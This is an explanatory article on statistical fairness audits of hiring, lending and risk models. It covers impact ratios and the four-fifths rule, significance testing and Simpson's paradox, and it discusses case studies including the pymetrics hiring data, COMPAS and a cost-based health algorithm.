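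Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source fairness toolkit, reports that men had a higher overall admission rate than women in graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. Yet only 4 of 85 departments showed a bias against women, and 6 showed one against men. Women had tended to apply to more competitive departments. An assessor can account for differences in where people apply by comparing groups within each job or department. But if the employer steers women towards jobs with few openings, a comparison within jobs will miss that harm.

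### Scores and cutoffs

Many models give each person a score, and the employer chooses the cutoff. For these tools, the New York auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. In an example from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". 54% of the men and 45% of the women score above the median, for a ratio of 0.82. The gap is much larger when applicants are grouped by both sex and race or ethnicity: 75% of Hispanic men score above the median, compared with 25% of Asian women, for a ratio of 0.33.

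The department first proposed comparing average scores. Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits*, a post by a company that sells AI auditing services, shows how easily a developer could manipulate that measure. If two groups average 20 and 30, the ratio is 0.67. Adding 30 points to everyone's score makes the averages 50 and 60 and raises the ratio to 0.83, although nobody's rank has changed. This would not affect the result of the median method, because the median would also rise by 30 points.

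It can still hide a gap at the top of the scale. Suppose ten people from each group receive these scores:

- Group A: 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 75, 76, 77, 78, 79
- Group B: 45, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55

The overall median is 50. Five people in each group score above it, so both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1. The ratio is very different if the employer invites more or fewer than half the applicants.

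| People invited | From A | From B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 for B |
| Top 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 for B |
| Top 10 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Top 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 for A |

If the employer uses a fixed cutoff, the assessor can compute the ratio there. Otherwise, the assessor can try a range of cutoffs. Fairlearn's definition of demographic parity for scores requires that, for every possible cutoff, the same share of each group scores above it. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between groups at any cutoff, measures how far a model is from meeting that definition. In the example it is 50 percentage points. Checking several cutoffs also guards against an employer who picks one because it happens to equalize selection rates. Raghavan and Kim warn that the scores may still favor one group at such a cutoff, which can affect later decisions if interviewers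 see the ranking.

Some decisions never involve a cutoff. A lender may use a model to set interest rates or credit limits, for instance. A common measure in lending is the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

(average for B − average for A) ÷ standard deviation

If A's average credit score is 700, B's is 685 and the standard deviation is 50, the standardized mean difference is −0.3. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Adding the same amount to everyone's score or changing the scale from points to percentages doesn't change it. But the measure only compares averages, so it is zero in the example with 20 applicants, where both groups average 50.

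This measure also helps explain why selective employers tend to have lower impact ratios. Suppose the credit scores in groups A and B follow bell curves with the same spread, and the model and applicants stay the same while the cutoff changes. At a cutoff of 650, 84% of A and 76% of B qualify, so the ratio is 0.90. At 700, the ratio is 0.76. At 800, 2.3% of A and 1.1% of B qualify, and the ratio drops to 0.47.

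### Rankings

Recruiters who search a database often see a ranked list. Everyone on it is visible, but people near the top get most of the attention. Exposure measures account for this by weighting each position, commonly by 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.36 for sixth.

If three people from group A occupy the first three places and three from group B the next three, A's average exposure is 0.71 and B's is 0.39, a ratio of 0.55. An assessor who only checked who appeared on the list would find no disparity. Even if the groups alternate, starting with A, the ratio is only 0.75. One group has to take first place in any single list, so it makes sense to average exposure over many searches. The ratio also depends on the weights. It drops to 0.34 for the first list if attention falls off faster, in proportion to 1 ÷ rank. Ideally, the weights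 should come from data on which profiles recruiters open.

For a search tool, it may also be unclear who counts as an applicant. Raghavan and Kim discuss a tool that recommends the ten people on a platform who best match a job, none of whom applied. Suppose it recommends eight men and two women. If the platform has equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio for women is 0.25. If the assessor counts only people in the relevant industry, three-quarters of whom are men, the ratio is 0.75. If the assessor counts only qualified people, 80% of whom are men, the ratio is 1. A company could choose the pool that makes its tool look best.

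### More than two outcomes

When a model sorts people into more than two classes, the impact ratio depends on which classes the assessor combines. Suppose a hiring model rejects 40% of each group. It invites 40% of group A to an interview and fast-tracks 20%, while for group B it invites 55% and fast-tracks 5%. The impact ratio is 1 if the assessor merges the interview and fast-track classes into "not rejected", but 0.25 for the fast track alone.

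*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the largest gap between any two groups in any class. In the invented example, this gap is 15 percentage points. The measure also covers intersectional groups.

The approach was tested on a model trained to predict which of three classes, defined by income and education, each person in the Adult dataset belonged to. The shares of men and women whom the model placed in the class with low income and low education differed by only 5 percentage points. The gap was 27 points for the high-income class and 32 for the class with low income and high education. Testing only the first class against the rest would therefore have missed most of the disparity. The new measure gives 32 points, the largest of the three gaps, so checking each class separately would also have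 revealed it.

The measure does not show which class is desirable or which group is worse off. It also tends to grow when groups are small, because the largest of many noisy gaps is often large by chance. Grazioso and colleagues compared groups defined by gender and international status in a student dropout dataset. The largest gap averaged 48 points over ten test sets, but no single class had an average gap above 41. The class with the largest gap must therefore have varied between test sets, which suggests that chance played a part.

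### The rule in software and as a training target

Raghavan and Kim explain that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, though developers often treat 0.8 as the legal line between discrimination and fairness. American courts have generally declined to use this threshold as the test and tend to rely on statistical significance instead. Even a convincing disparity completes only the first of the three steps in a disparate impact case.

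Watkins and Chen argue that computer scientists lost these qualifications when they turned the rule into a formula and called it "disparate impact". An influential 2015 paper divided the minority's selection rate by the majority's, whereas the Guidelines divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If the majority's rate is 50% and two smaller groups have rates of 60% and 45%, the group at 45% has a ratio of 0.90 under the paper's method and 0.75 under the Guidelines. Watkins and Chen acknowledge that the 2015 paper used 0.8 only for convenience of notation, and that its influence on later software is hard to prove.

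In a 2022 survey of seven fairness toolkits, all but Fairlearn suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas applied it to error rates as well, and Audit-AI's documentation described it as a legal requirement. A tool for mortgage lenders also used it, although the main US fair lending regulations do not mention it. Fairlearn calls the threshold "wrong in many scenarios". Even so, Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who, seeing no threshold in Fairlearn, took the 80% figure from another toolkit.

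The rule also creates problems as a training target, when a developer seeks the most accurate model whose impact ratio is at least 0.8. The ratio depends only on how many people the model selects from each group, so in the hiring example, the company could satisfy the rule by selecting any four more people from B, qualified or not. Or it could reject ten people from A whom it would otherwise have selected, which would help nobody in B. A model that selected people at random would pass as well.

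Raghavan and Kim add that automatic optimization can replace specialists' judgment. Industrial psychologists have long used the four-fifths ratio, but they weigh it against evidence that a test predicts performance and try to understand why groups score differently. A program that enforces the ratio does neither, so a developer who wants to avoid relying heavily on an applicant's school, for example, has to include that in the instructions.

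Companies can also make a model look fairer without changing it, for example by adding well-qualified people from the disadvantaged group to the test data. Even an honest result may not apply elsewhere, since a model that passes with applicants in New York can fail with those in Atlanta. According to Raghavan and Kim, developers often test a model, remove the features that contribute to a disparity and repeat until it passes. This can reduce real disparities, but it can also leave their cause in place while making a lawsuit harder to bring.

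The argument for the rule is that a simple screen helps people decide what to investigate. An agency with thousands of complaints cannot investigate each one in depth, but selection rates are easy to calculate. Raghavan and Kim accept much of this argument for selection-rate comparisons in general, though they prefer tests that account for chance. These comparisons don't use labels, so biased labels cannot distort them. If a company's past managers undervalued women, a model that copies their judgments may look accurate, but comparing selection rates will still reveal the low rate for women. Pressure to reduce the disparity can also lead companies to look for a less discriminatory alternative, since models with similar accuracy can differ widely in their selection rates.

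This is a good argument for investigating a low ratio, but it doesn't justify stopping an audit because the ratio is high. The four-fifths rule would never flag the background check that 95% of one group and 90% of another pass. Raghavan and Kim would keep selection rates in audits and add measures of the model's accuracy for each group. They also wouldn't let a passing result protect a company from later challenges, because that would give companies a reason to choose test data that makes their models look good.

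## When does a measured gap count as a real one?

Two groups can have different selection rates by chance alone. If a company decided every application by flipping a coin, the rates would rarely match exactly, and with few applicants they could be far apart. Before acting on an impact ratio, an assessor needs to know how easily chance could have produced it. The assessor also has to decide which applicants to compare, because pooling several jobs or splitting people into finer groups can create a gap, hide one or reverse it.

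### Testing for chance

The standard tool is the two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap between two selection rates by the size of gap that chance typically produces:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups together. In the hiring example, the model selects 736 of 1,400 people, so p is 0.526:

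z = (0.56 − 0.44) ÷ √(0.526 × 0.474 × (1/1,000 + 1/400)) ≈ 4.1

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction. If both groups have the same chance of selection, luck alone produces a gap that large about 5% of the time, and a z of at least 4.1 about 1 time in 20,000. These probabilities are called p-values. The calculation assumes that the model treats the groups alike, so a p-value of 5% does not mean there is a 5% chance that this is true.

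The result depends heavily on the number of applicants:

| Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 of 1,000 | 176 of 400 | 0.79 | 4.1 | 0.69 to 0.89 |
| 56 of 100 | 11 of 25 | 0.79 | 1.1 | 0.49 to 1.26 |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The second row has the same selection rates as the first, but with so few applicants, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 percentage points or more about 28% of the time. In the third row, the rates are only one percentage point apart, yet z is higher than in the hiring example.

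The last column gives a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true ratio. To compute it, the assessor takes the natural logarithm of the impact ratio and adds and subtracts

1.96 × √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of people selected. Raising *e* to the two results gives the ends of the interval. In the hiring example, the interval excludes 1 but includes 0.8. There is strong evidence that the model selects people from B at a lower rate, and much weaker evidence that the true ratio is below four-fifths.

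### How large a gap matters

*Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of a manual for American judges, warns against treating a small p-value as a sign of a large disparity. If a company hires 52% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants, a big enough sample will make the gap highly significant, but it will still be only 3 percentage points. The chapter cites a Colorado case in which Black people made up 7.7% of the population and 7.4% of jury panels. The disparity was highly statistically significant, but the court considered it too small to matter under the Constitution. Kaye and Stern suggest that confidence intervals may be more useful than significance tests because they draw attention to the size of an effect.

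US appeals courts disagree about whether workers must show that a disparity is practically as well as statistically significant. In *Jones v. City of Boston*, the First Circuit held that they need not show practical significance. Its position has some merit when one model screens many people. Closing the one-point gap in the third row would mean 1,000 more selections from group B, and if the developer could easily close it, the small percentage would be a poor reason to leave it in place.

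### Small groups

The four-fifths rule often raises false alarms when groups are small. If coin flips decided the applications of 100 people in group A and 25 in group B, one group's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's about 31% of the time. With 1,000 and 400 applicants, this would almost never happen. Management researchers noticed the problem soon after the rule appeared. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* gives a method for computing the exact chance of a false alarm and of a missed disparity.

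The z-test also becomes unreliable when groups are small, because it relies on a bell-curve approximation. Suppose the model selects 8 of 10 applicants from group A and 3 of 10 from group B. The z-statistic is 2.2, which is significant at the 5% level. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by taking the 11 selections as fixed and counting the ways to distribute them among the 20 applicants. There are 167,960 ways, and 5,860 of them (3.5%) give group B three or fewer selections. Results at least as lopsided in B's favor are equally common, so the p-value is 7%, which is not significant.

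Watkins and Chen note that courts regard both Fisher's test and the chi-squared test as reliable, and that when the two tests disagree, a judge has to choose between them based on the facts of the case. (For two groups, the basic chi-squared test always agrees with the z-test.) An assessor can also get a lower p-value by testing only for a disadvantage to group B, which here gives 3.5% instead of 7%. Kaye and Stern do not object to such one-sided tests as long as the analyst discloses the choice and nobody treats 5% as a decisive cutoff.

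A nonsignificant result, such as one from testing a model on a few dozen people, may only mean that the sample is too small. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real disparity. If the true selection rates are 56% for group A and 44% for group B, a z-test with 100 applicants from A and 25 from B will find a significant gap only about 19% of the time. To raise this to 80% with the same mix of groups, the assessor would need about 680 people from A and 170 from B. Kaye and Stern recommend calling a nonsignificant result from a low-powered study inconclusive rather than negative.

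### Many comparisons

An audit by sex, race and every combination of the two can easily involve 20 comparisons. If the model treats everyone alike and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gap will look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This makes false alarms rare but also hides many real disparities.

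The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, known as the false discovery rate, at or below 5%. The assessor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, which is 0.05 times its position in the list divided by the number of tests. The assessor then finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that result and every one before it. For example, suppose tests of five jobs give these p-values:

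| Position in list | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without any correction, the assessor would flag the first four jobs. With Bonferroni, only the first would remain.

How strict a test for a real gap should be depends on what happens when it flags one. If the only result is a closer look at the model, a few false alarms do little harm. Courts also have some flexibility. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works*, which Kaye and Stern discuss, an expert found that layoffs had a significant disparate impact on three of five overlapping groups of older workers. The appeals court held that the expert did not have to use a particular conservative correction for testing several groups. No correction helps much if an analyst tries many comparisons and reports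 only the most striking, so an audit should list every test.

### How pooling can reverse a gap

In the Berkeley graduate admissions of 1973, the university accepted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. The impact ratio was about 0.8 and z was almost 10, so chance was not a plausible explanation. But the gap did not carry over to most individual departments. University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest:

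| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. They did worse overall because 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. To remove the effect of where people applied, the University of Pennsylvania calculation averages the departments' rates for each sex, weighting every department by its total number of applicants. The result is 39% for men and 43% for women. Across the whole campus, a similar adjustment leaves a small but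 statistically significant advantage for women. A search for a court opinion, described in *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), found no sign of the lawsuit against the university that retellings often mention.

The significance test correctly ruled out chance as the cause of Berkeley's admissions gap, but a gap can have many causes other than chance and bias. Comparing men and women within departments made sense because departments made the admission decisions.

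### The pymetrics study

Pooling can also hide disparities. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all the applications with its models. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 received a recommendation, and the rest were unlikely to be considered further. The games did not ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before use.

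Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, so the pooled figures satisfy the four-fifths rule. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers also pooled the data and found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because the American guidelines apply job by job. They counted a position as having a disparate impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and a z-test comparing it with the group selected at the highest rate was significant. They excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race, and used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for their main results.

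| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Disparate impact before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Disparate impact after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Group's applications to these positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) | 2,081 (1.6%) | 5,232 (0.8%) |
| Group's members who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

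The last two rows use the corrected results. The share of applications is higher than the share of positions because some of the affected positions drew many applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, gives a hypothetical example of how such gaps disappear in a total. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out.

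The procedure flagged 82 positions for Black applicants but only 6 for Hispanic applicants, who were about as numerous, so chance probably explains few of the 82. But comparing each group with the one selected at the highest rate slightly exaggerates disparities, because that rate may be high partly by chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not remove this effect.

Missing data are a bigger problem. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and Bommasani and colleagues did not estimate it. They expect that they undercounted disparities as a result, because many positions fell below the 30-person floor and affected applicants went uncounted. Low statistical power also tends to cause undercounting. With 30 people from one group and 1,000 from another, and selection rates around 55%, a gap must be at least 18 percentage points to be significant. But people who report their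 race may differ from those who don't, which could bias the rates at particular positions in either direction.

The study also cannot show that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well applicants would have done the work, so they could not judge whether the models were job-related or whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. They did not know whom the employers hired. Many applicants lived outside the United States, where Title VII usually doesn't apply. Models that read résumés might also behave differently from models that use games.

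Testing each position separately still doesn't show whether the same person is rejected by many employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Some employers shared a model, and pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days. In a simulation by Bommasani and colleagues, people had to apply to 25 positions to cut their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

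### Combinations of race and sex

A model can have equal selection rates by race and by sex but very unequal rates for combinations of the two. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a population split evenly into Black men, Black women, white men and white women. If a model selects every Black man and white woman and nobody else, it selects half of each race and half of each sex. An audit that checked race and sex separately would find an impact ratio of 1 for each, although the model rejects every Black woman. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, and they found less extreme versions when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for correcting bias often equalize outcomes by single characteristics while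 leaving substantial gaps between intersectional groups.

Testing combinations of characteristics, such as sex and disability, leaves much smaller groups. If half of the 400 people in group B are women and a tenth of those women have a disability, the group includes only 20 disabled women. In New York City's worked example, the true selection rate for the 17 Native American women could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 64%, so their impact ratio of 0.79 is very weak evidence of a real gap by itself.

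In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found disparate impact against Black women in 8.5% of the positions they could test and against Black men in 9.7%, slightly below the 10.6% for Black applicants as a whole. But those positions received 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's, well above the overall 26%, so intersectional testing found disparities that affected a larger share of applications. Part of the increase may come from comparing more groups, because the highest of eight selection rates tends to be higher than the highest of four, which lowers every other group's ratio to it.

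With more characteristics, testing every group one by one soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues therefore search for the worst-treated group. They measure unfairness as

group's share of all applicants × |overall selection rate − group's selection rate|

and require the result to stay below a chosen limit for every group in a large family, such as all combinations of the protected characteristics. They prove that finding the worst violation is essentially as hard as learning to predict the model's decisions from those characteristics. No fast method is likely to work in every case, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well in practice. On a dataset about crime in American communities, Kearns and colleagues used this approach with 18 protected attributes.

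Multiplying the gap by the group's share prevents constant false alarms over tiny groups, but it also protects those groups poorly. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of applicants can never exceed the limit, even if the model rejects every member. An assessor also cannot demand equality for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it misjudges. Someone still has to decide which groups matter, and small ones may need other evidence, such as data from a longer period or a close reading of individual cases.

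### Adjusting for experience and other factors

The Berkeley analysis compared people who applied to the same department. An employer may want to go further and compare people with the same experience. Suppose applicants in the hiring example differ as follows:

| | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|
| At least five years' experience | 465 of 750 (62%) | 62 of 100 (62%) |
| Less experience | 95 of 250 (38%) | 114 of 300 (38%) |
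| All applicants | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 176 of 400 (44%) |

The gap disappears among equally experienced applicants. To adjust for several factors at once, assessors usually fit a regression, a statistical model that estimates how selection varies with group membership when the other factors stay the same.

Adjusting for experience helps show whether the model treats equally experienced people differently. But if the concern is that the model's reliance on experience has a disparate impact, the adjustment removes the effect the assessor is trying to measure. Duke Power, for example, required a diploma and passing test scores for transfers. If an assessor had compared only workers who met those requirements, Black and white workers might have had the same chance of a transfer, and the comparison would have hidden the disparity that the workers sued over. An employer that uses the model can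 still argue that experience predicts performance, but it has to prove this in the second step of a disparate impact case.

Some factors can also reflect earlier discrimination. If the company used to keep members of group B out of the jobs where people gain experience, it created the difference in experience that it now uses to explain the gap. Managers' ratings may likewise reflect the managers' bias. If the assessor adjusts for a close proxy for group membership, such as postcode in a segregated city, little of the gap may remain, whatever caused it.

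Adjusting for a factor such as experience can reveal a disparity as well as hide one. If the model selected half of each group, the impact ratio would be 1 even if group B's applicants were more experienced. Only a comparison of equally experienced applicants would show that B was at a disadvantage.

For these reasons, it is best to report the unadjusted gap first and then show how much adjusting for each factor reduces it. Any proposed explanation for the gap also needs its own evidence. Kaye and Stern contrast two cases in which employers attributed significant gaps to women's lack of interest in certain jobs. Sears supported the claim with surveys and testimony, and the appeals court accepted it. General Telephone offered no such support, and another appeals court held that the claim was not enough to rebut the statistics.

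## What do error rates show that selection rates miss?

A company can equalize selection rates by choosing carefully from one group and carelessly from another. If the company in the hiring example selected 500 qualified applicants from group A and 200 applicants from group B at random, the impact ratio would be 1, but 83% of A's qualified applicants would be selected, compared with about 50% of B's. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) notes that this can happen by accident when a developer has little training data on one group. Error rates reveal the problem because they compare each decision with the label.

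### Error rates in the hiring example

The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants who are selected, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants who are selected. Precision is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 480 ÷ 600 = 0.80 | 128 ÷ 160 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 80 ÷ 400 = 0.20 | 48 ÷ 240 = 0.20 |
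| Precision | 480 ÷ 560 = 0.857 | 128 ÷ 176 = 0.727 |

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds, which requires every group to have the same true positive and false positive rates. The model meets this criterion exactly, although its impact ratio of 0.79 is below the four-fifths threshold. Qualified people are equally likely to be selected whichever group they belong to, and the same is true of unqualified people, so the gap in selection rates comes entirely from the groups' different base rates.

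However, the model fails predictive parity, which requires equal precision. About 14% of the people it selects from A are unqualified, compared with 27% of those from B. This gap has a z-statistic of 4.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that such criteria cannot all hold when base rates differ.

Equal opportunity is a looser criterion that requires only equal true positive rates. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The criterion does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

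Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity allow a perfectly accurate model even when base rates differ. A useless model that rejects everybody also satisfies both criteria, because its error rates are the same in every group. An assessor should therefore report the error rates as well as the gaps between groups. Fairlearn summarizes equalized odds as the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, without showing which rate that gap comes from.

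### Who bears each error

The harm from each kind of gap depends on whether the model hands out something people want or something they fear.

| A group has a... | If the model selects people for a job or loan | If the model flags people for a fraud check |
|---|---|---|
| Lower true positive rate | More of its qualified people miss out | More of its rule-breakers escape a check |
| Higher false positive rate | The employer or lender makes more bad choices, and more borrowers may end up in default | More of its innocent people face an investigation |
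| Lower precision | The employer can rely less on a selection from this group | More of its investigations find nothing |

Fairlearn suggests equal opportunity for cases where a false negative does much more harm than a false positive, as in many hiring decisions. In a fraud check, the false positive rate matters most to innocent people. Precision matters most to whoever acts on the result, but it can also affect applicants. If people selected from one group often fail at the job, the group may get a bad reputation that hurts its qualified members.

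Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives companies a better incentive to improve their models. A lender that must equalize error rates bears the cost of a poor model itself, so it has a reason to collect better information about the people the model misclassifies.

### How to read a calibration table

A score is calibrated if it corresponds to the same observed frequency of the outcome in every group. To check this, an assessor compares the outcomes of people who have the same score. Suppose the hiring model scores applicants from 1 to 4, and the company selects everyone with a 3 or a 4:

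| Score | Applicants from A | Qualified | Applicants from B | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 | 450 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| 3 | 60 | 30 (50%) | 76 | 38 (50%) |
| 2 | 300 | 120 (40%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| 1 | 140 | 0 (0%) | 144 | 0 (0%) |

The percentages match in every row, so a recruiter can read each score the same way for everyone. Precision still differs, because 89% of the people selected from A have a score of 4, compared with 57% of those from B.

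*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a risk score that corresponds to different reoffending rates for men and women. COMPAS, a tool used in American courts, predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, more than 60% of men with a score of 7 reoffended, but fewer than half of women with the same score did. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who read the score the same way for both sexes would detain some women who posed less risk than men who were released.

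Calibration alone is a weak safeguard. Since 40% of group B is qualified, a model that gave every member of B a 40% chance of being qualified would be calibrated for B. If the company selected only people with at least a 50% chance, it would reject everyone in B, including all 160 qualified applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighborhoods. A bank that looks only at postcodes can produce calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people in high-risk areas.

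### When the label is wrong

Error rates, precision and calibration are all measured against recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose managers wrongly recorded 40 qualified people in group B as unqualified, and the model rejected 32 of them. B's true positive rate appears to be 80% (128 of 160), but it is really 68% (136 of 200). An assessor who has only the managers' records would still conclude that the model satisfies equalized odds.

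The best-known real case is a commercial model that American health systems use to find patients who need extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, studied the model using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for this help if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

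Although the model did not use race, Black patients at the 97th percentile of its scores had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

The cause was the model's training label, the cost of a patient's care, which the developer had used as a stand-in for illness. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients had trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, and that mistrust and doctors' attitudes also reduced the care Black patients received.

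The model was roughly calibrated for cost but badly miscalibrated for illness, so an audit that used cost as the label would have found little wrong. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

To estimate the effect on the program, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new model would probably achieve less, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no model knows in advance. When the researchers trained three models that differed only in their labels, the change was smaller but still large:

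| Label | Share of all costs in top 3% of scores | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random within each score level. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions within each score level would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

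The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a label that combined health and cost, without changing the inputs or training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it did not measure whether patients received better care.

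Developers cannot always find a better label. Courts rarely have anything but arrest and conviction records, which policing distorts. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that developers often predict arrests for violent crime instead of minor crime, on the assumption that violent crime arrests are less distorted.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even when a label is accurate, employers and lenders usually don't have it for the applicants they rejected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In the hiring example, the company could calculate precision from the 560 people it selected from A and the 176 from B. It could not calculate the true or false positive rates, because it would not know that it had rejected 120 qualified people from A and 32 from B.

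If applicants' records contain everything that influenced the hiring decision, an assessor can reasonably assume that rejected applicants would have performed like hired applicants with similar records. But if interviewers also noticed talent that the records don't show, the people they hired are probably better than the people they rejected with the same records. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) used causal diagrams to show that if the true outcome influences who enters the data, tests of error rates and calibration may be invalid unless the assessor makes explicit assumptions about that influence.

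A random sample avoids much of this problem. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to choose which claims to investigate for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with sick children. In 2017 it also investigated some claims at random. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analyzed 5,082 cases the model had selected and 1,047 random ones. The random cases gave an estimate of how often each group made mistakes, including in claims the model would not have flagged.

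| Group compared | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood of a flag without a mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign with Swedish background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree with degree | 3.3 times | More than 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Below with above median income | 3.0 times | More than 3 times | 1.09 times |

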